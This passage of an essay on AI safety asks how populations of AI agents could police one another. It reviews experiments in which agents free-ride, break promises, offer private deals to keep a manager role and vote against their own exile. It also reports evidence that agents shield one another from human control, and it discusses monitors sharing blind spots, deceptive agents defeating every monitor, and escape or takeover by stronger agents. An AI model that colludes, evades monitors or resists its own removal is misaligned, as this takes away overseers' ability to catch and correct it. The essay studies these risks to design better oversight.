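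The program follows fixed rules and has no interests, so firms cannot bribe it or persuade it to join them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforceable penalties work better than written rules, but it does not test whether agents would police one another. A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*, proposes a broader system that spreads enforcement across a network of people and AI agents. The paper argues that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because agents that behave well alone can still collude.

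### Do agents punish free riders?

In other experiments, the agents themselves do the punishing. Most use a public goods game, which has the same kind of common fund as the model of bribery. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping its own money.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions more than 99 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment. But people punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, whereas every AI model rewarded more than it punished. Llama's ratio of punishment to reward was 0.06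 to 1.

Some models trained to reason step by step cooperated much less. OpenAI's o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, and it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less 69 per cent of the time. Its written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Rewards sustained cooperation among agents that were already willing to contribute, but the experiment did not test whether rewards would control a determined free rider in the same group.

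Deterrence also requires agents to adjust to what others do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found little sign of this in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Human contributions usually fall over repeated rounds as people respond to free riders, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models also kept contributing in the final round, when a calculating player would stop. Agents that adjust so little during a game might not respond to punishment either.

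#### Giving one agent the power to punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, made one agent in a group of five a manager with the power to punish and reward the rest. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of its turns without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. Qwen Plus contributed in none of its turns without a manager and in between 56 and 76 per cent with one, but it continued to break its promises about how much it would give.

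The manager explains less of this difference than it seems, because the groups with managers could also exchange messages and those without could not. In a separate test without managers, messages alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. Groups of five different models give a fairer comparison, since all of them could exchange messages. At least 99 per cent of turns included a contribution when these groups had an elected manager, and the figure was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without one in every group that included Qwen.

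When managers received a salary, all the models except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep the job, although Claude and Qwen had already done so when the job was unpaid. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in only 8.3 per cent of elections, and two models mostly passed the job back and forth. The managers had more authority than the other agents but were not necessarily more capable, so the study does not show how a capability gap would affect policing.

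Agents may also be reluctant to accept penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes agents that shared a fishery and could vote to exile members when there were too few fish. They voted against their own removal. Across 5,760 votes, a shortage of fish made agents more willing to exile others, but telling them that the rules allowed exile, or that it would not harm the exiled agent, made little difference.

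### Why copies make weak police

Chassang suggests training agents to recognise violations by other agents, keep the evidence and report it to people. A company could cheaply run thousands of copies of one model as monitors, but adding copies helps much less than adding monitors that make different mistakes.

Suppose that each monitor catches 30 per cent of violations. If ten monitors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one catches a given violation is

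$$1-(1-0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If all ten monitors miss the same violations, they catch 30 per cent between them, the same as a single monitor. If they act alike on half of all violations and independently on the rest, they catch about 64 per cent.

Copies of a model are close to the worst case because they have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. An agent that finds a way to deceive one copy can probably use it on the others, although the copies' answers vary somewhat at random and each copy may see different evidence.

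Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the problems that better monitors miss may also overlap more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

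Multiple-choice tests are only indirect evidence about monitoring, because in monitoring one correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation. Acting on every alarm would catch harmful actions that only one monitor flagged, but it would also produce more false alarms. If ten independent monitors each flag 2 per cent of harmless actions, together they flag about 18 per cent. People or a more reliable system would have to check these cases.

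An AI agent that notices a violation may also fail to report it, and there is some evidence that AI agents shield one another from human control. Using a mixture of models might reduce both this risk and the number of shared blind spots, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In the study of wrong answers, one model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Developers would have to test their monitors on the same set of violations to find those that every monitor misses.

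## What happens when some AI agents far outgrow the rest?

Even a varied group of monitors may fail against an agent far more capable than any of them. How likely such an agent is to appear depends on how much AI models differ in capability now and whether the gap is growing.

### How large is the gap?

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures it mostly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

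Closed models, which companies run on their own servers, are ahead of open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lead by finding when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

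A fixed lag in time means a fixed ratio of time horizons. If horizons double every $T$ months, a model that is $L$ months behind has a horizon smaller by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

If one side lags the other by three months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's horizon is about 1.8 times as long. That ratio stays the same while both sides keep improving at this rate, but the difference in hours grows. Horizons of 27 and 15 hours today would become about 272 and 153 hours in a year.

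Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests that anyone can see. The table converts these lags into rough ratios by applying a doubling time for software tasks to other kinds of test.

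| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag | Implied ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general index | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Average open-weight lag in 2026, Epoch AI's index | 4 months | 2.2 |
| Best American open-weight model, general index | 177 days | 3.1 |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 4.7–6.9 |

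If the two groups improved at different speeds, the ratio would change. Suppose they start level, and the leaders double their horizon every 3.6 months while the rest take 7.2 months. After three years the leaders have doubled ten times and the rest five, so the ratio is $2^{10}/2^5 = 32$. By Raschka's method, the rest would then be 18 months behind.

Open-weight models have not fallen behind like this so far. Raschka's figures for their lag at launch range from about two to six months, with no clear trend since 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag is now four months, close to its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months compared with 5.5. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. It may take longer, because followers can copy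 methods that the leaders have already tested, and they will have less to copy as the gap narrows. All these figures leave out models that companies have not released.

The leading companies are also close to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch AI's index in October, with one from Google just behind.

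### Can a lead compound?

A lead could grow if a company used its best models to build better ones faster than its rivals could. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

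If only one company doubled its speed, the result would resemble the example with a ratio of 32. But rivals can buy access to the same models once they are on sale, so the lead compounds mainly when a company keeps its best models to itself. Another objection is that research may run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling in speed rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

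### Why a long time horizon is not power

METR's tasks mostly measure how much a model can do by itself, not whether it can impose an outcome on others. A model with a 27-hour time horizon has little power if it cannot reach the internet, and a much weaker program that controls its server can shut it down.

The measurements are also less exact than the ratios suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected all models equally would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Equal ratios can also represent unequal gains in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was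 much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models do less well at work that requires judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projections were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies saw in their own work. This is one commentator's calculation, but it is a good reason not to treat a ratio of time horizons as a ratio of power. Direct contests between stronger and weaker agents would be a better guide.

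### Which biological results still apply?

Frank's prediction that the strong do most of the policing applies only when differences in resources are small. In the earlier example, the formula stops working once the weaker half's resources fall 7.5 per cent below average. If the stronger half had 1.8 times the resources of the weaker half, the weaker half would be about 29 per cent below average. Frank conjectures that in such cases the weak do no policing at all.

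Frank's model also assumes that strength is a matter of luck and that offspring do not inherit it. An AI model's abilities, however, pass to every copy of its weights, and developers usually build the next version on what they learned from the last. A strong AI lineage could therefore multiply and grow stronger at the same time, which Frank's equations do not describe.

An enforcer becomes harder to keep honest as it outgrows the others, because they are less able to punish it for cheating. Controlling agents through a resource they need depends less on strength. For example, a cleverer honeybee larva would still depend on the workers for food.

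### Can many weak agents restrain a strong one?

Having many weaker agents helps most with detection, but the number needed rises quickly as the capability gap widens. If 22 independent monitors each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a violation, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. If the gap widens until each has only a 1 per cent chance, it takes 230 monitors to reach the same 90 per cent. The weaker agents may not even outnumber the strong one, because a strong model can run as many copies of itself as its computing power allows.

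Withholding a resource gets harder as the number of suppliers grows, because a single supplier can break a boycott. Suppose 100 companies could sell computing power to a dangerous agent, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them refuse is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. A few suppliers that people can supervise closely would be easier to hold to an agreement, but they would also have more power.

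Chassang concedes that boycotts like those in his farming game would fail if production became concentrated. A small extension of his model suggests that even partial independence is enough to defeat them. Let a selfish farm produce a fraction $v$ of the normal output without a partner. Norm enforcers send a share $s$ of their beer to humans and invest the rest, so when selfish farms are rare, they grow faster than the enforcers if

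$$v > 1-s$$

If enforcers give half their beer to humans, a selfish farm can outcompete them once it is a little more than half as productive on its own. If they gave away only a tenth, they could resist selfish farms until $v$ reached 0.9, but humans would receive much less.

Chassang adds that a few companies could supply most of the language models without controlling production, because the agents using those models could remain separate and have their own principles. But a company that can change or withdraw the model behind thousands of agents has power over all of them, whatever their principles.

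A powerful agent can also be controlled if others stop recognizing its power. A top macaque can stop fights largely because the other macaques agree that it is powerful. An AI agent may likewise depend on banks, courts and websites to accept its instructions, and they could refuse. This would restrain an agent that works through contracts and permissions, but not one that can break into the computers it needs.

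### Is superintelligence like cancer?

A more hopeful argument compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with a cancer cell. A cell that escapes the limits on growth becomes much stronger than its neighbours, but ordinary cells have achieved far more by cooperating to form large animals than any single cell could by growing without limit. On this view, the proper rival to a superintelligence is human civilisation as a whole, and people should work on organising themselves better instead of building something they cannot control.

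A strong part can lose to an organised whole, as the comparison with biology suggests. But bodies acquired their defences because countless animals with poorer ones died and others took their place. Humanity has only one civilisation, and no others to replace it if its defences fail. Most cancers also die with their hosts, so new ones have to start from nothing, whereas a copied AI system could keep what it had learned, more like the transmissible tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils.

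AI agents can organise too. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem already divided up work and shared results. A population of highly capable agents might resemble a rival body more than a tumour, and we can learn little from the history of cancer about which of two bodies would win.

### Keeping strong models in reserve

For unequal populations, Chassang suggests keeping some frontier models out of general use, so that monitors stay more capable than the agents they watch and those agents have no chance to learn the monitors' weaknesses. The idea comes from medicine, where the World Health Organization classes some antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, for use when others fail, because bacteria cannot adapt to a drug they rarely encounter.

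A model held in reserve loses its advantage as other models improve, whereas a reserve antibiotic keeps its advantage as long as bacteria don't become resistant. If the model's time horizon is four times that of the agents it monitors, and theirs doubles every 3.6 months, they catch up in 7.2 months. The developer would have to keep replacing the reserve model, and each time forgo the income from selling its best models. A rarely used monitor would also get little testing, so its faults might first appear in an emergency.

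He would also regulate experiments that deliberately extend AI abilities or search for ways around safeguards, much as governments regulate research on dangerous microbes. Oversight would depend on what the training might produce as well as on the starting model. This could slow the growth of a capability gap inside a laboratory, but regulators would need to predict abilities that developers often fail to foresee.

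### Limiting what each agent can do

Another response is to avoid building agents that can do everything. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose systems of specialised agents, each with deliberate limits on its abilities, information, tools or computing budget. In an office assistant, for example, no single agent would have private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication together, since a malicious page could then instruct it to send the data away. Other agents would check the results, and records of each exchange would help people trace a failure to the agent responsible.

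This resembles the way cells and insect workers lose abilities as the larger unit evolves. But bodies evolved this way while competing mostly with other bodies under similar limits. Hyland and colleagues accept that their systems would have less general ability for the same computing power, and consider the safety worth it. A rival that cares less about safety can avoid that loss of ability. Single agents may also do better at tasks that require one long chain of reasoning.

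The specialists also need a coordinator. If that coordinator is a highly capable agent with access to everything, the system has recreated the powerful agent it was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow duties, having several check one another, and leaving decisions to humans where safety is at stake. Cadotte's example of two lineages that supply each other's needs illustrates how limits on single agents can still fail when agents combine their abilities. Hyland and colleagues list collusion and attacks in which one party pretends to be many among the problems their approach would have to solve.

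### A dominant AI enforcer

Hendrycks proposed nearly the opposite, a dominant AI enforcer that would stop selfish AIs. This addresses the weakness of small monitors, because the enforcer would be stronger than any AI it had to restrain.

The danger is a corrupt enforcer that nobody can punish. A coalition of AIs would guard against this better than a single dominant AI, because its members could restrain any that cheated, as worker bees do. But the members must stay roughly equal and keep different interests or training. If one pulls ahead, or all are copies with the same fault, the coalition offers no more protection than a single enforcer. Another reason for caution is that when the main enforcers among the macaques were away, no other animal took over the policing.

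### Several layers of defence

Baldi and Segerie argue against relying on any single method of AI safety. They compare AI safety with the way societies restrain dangerous people through inborn empathy, upbringing, moral principles, laws, watchful neighbours and finally the police. The AI counterparts include safer designs, training on human feedback, written constitutions, AI agents that watch one another, and automatic shutdown when a system goes outside set limits. They also suggest exploring an autonomous AI police force that could catch malicious AIs.

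Layers of control work best together when they fail for different reasons. If each of six layers misses one dangerous action in ten and the failures are independent, all six miss only one dangerous action in a million. A large capability gap undermines that independence. If one dangerous action in a hundred comes from an agent able to defeat every layer, the combined failure rate is at least 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times higher.

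Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that neither evolution nor culture has made human intelligence safe. Human laws and police also developed among people of fairly similar ability. Even so, layers of control that depend on different things are harder to defeat together. For example, an agent that can deceive every monitor may still need electricity from a supplier with the authority and a working switch to cut it off.
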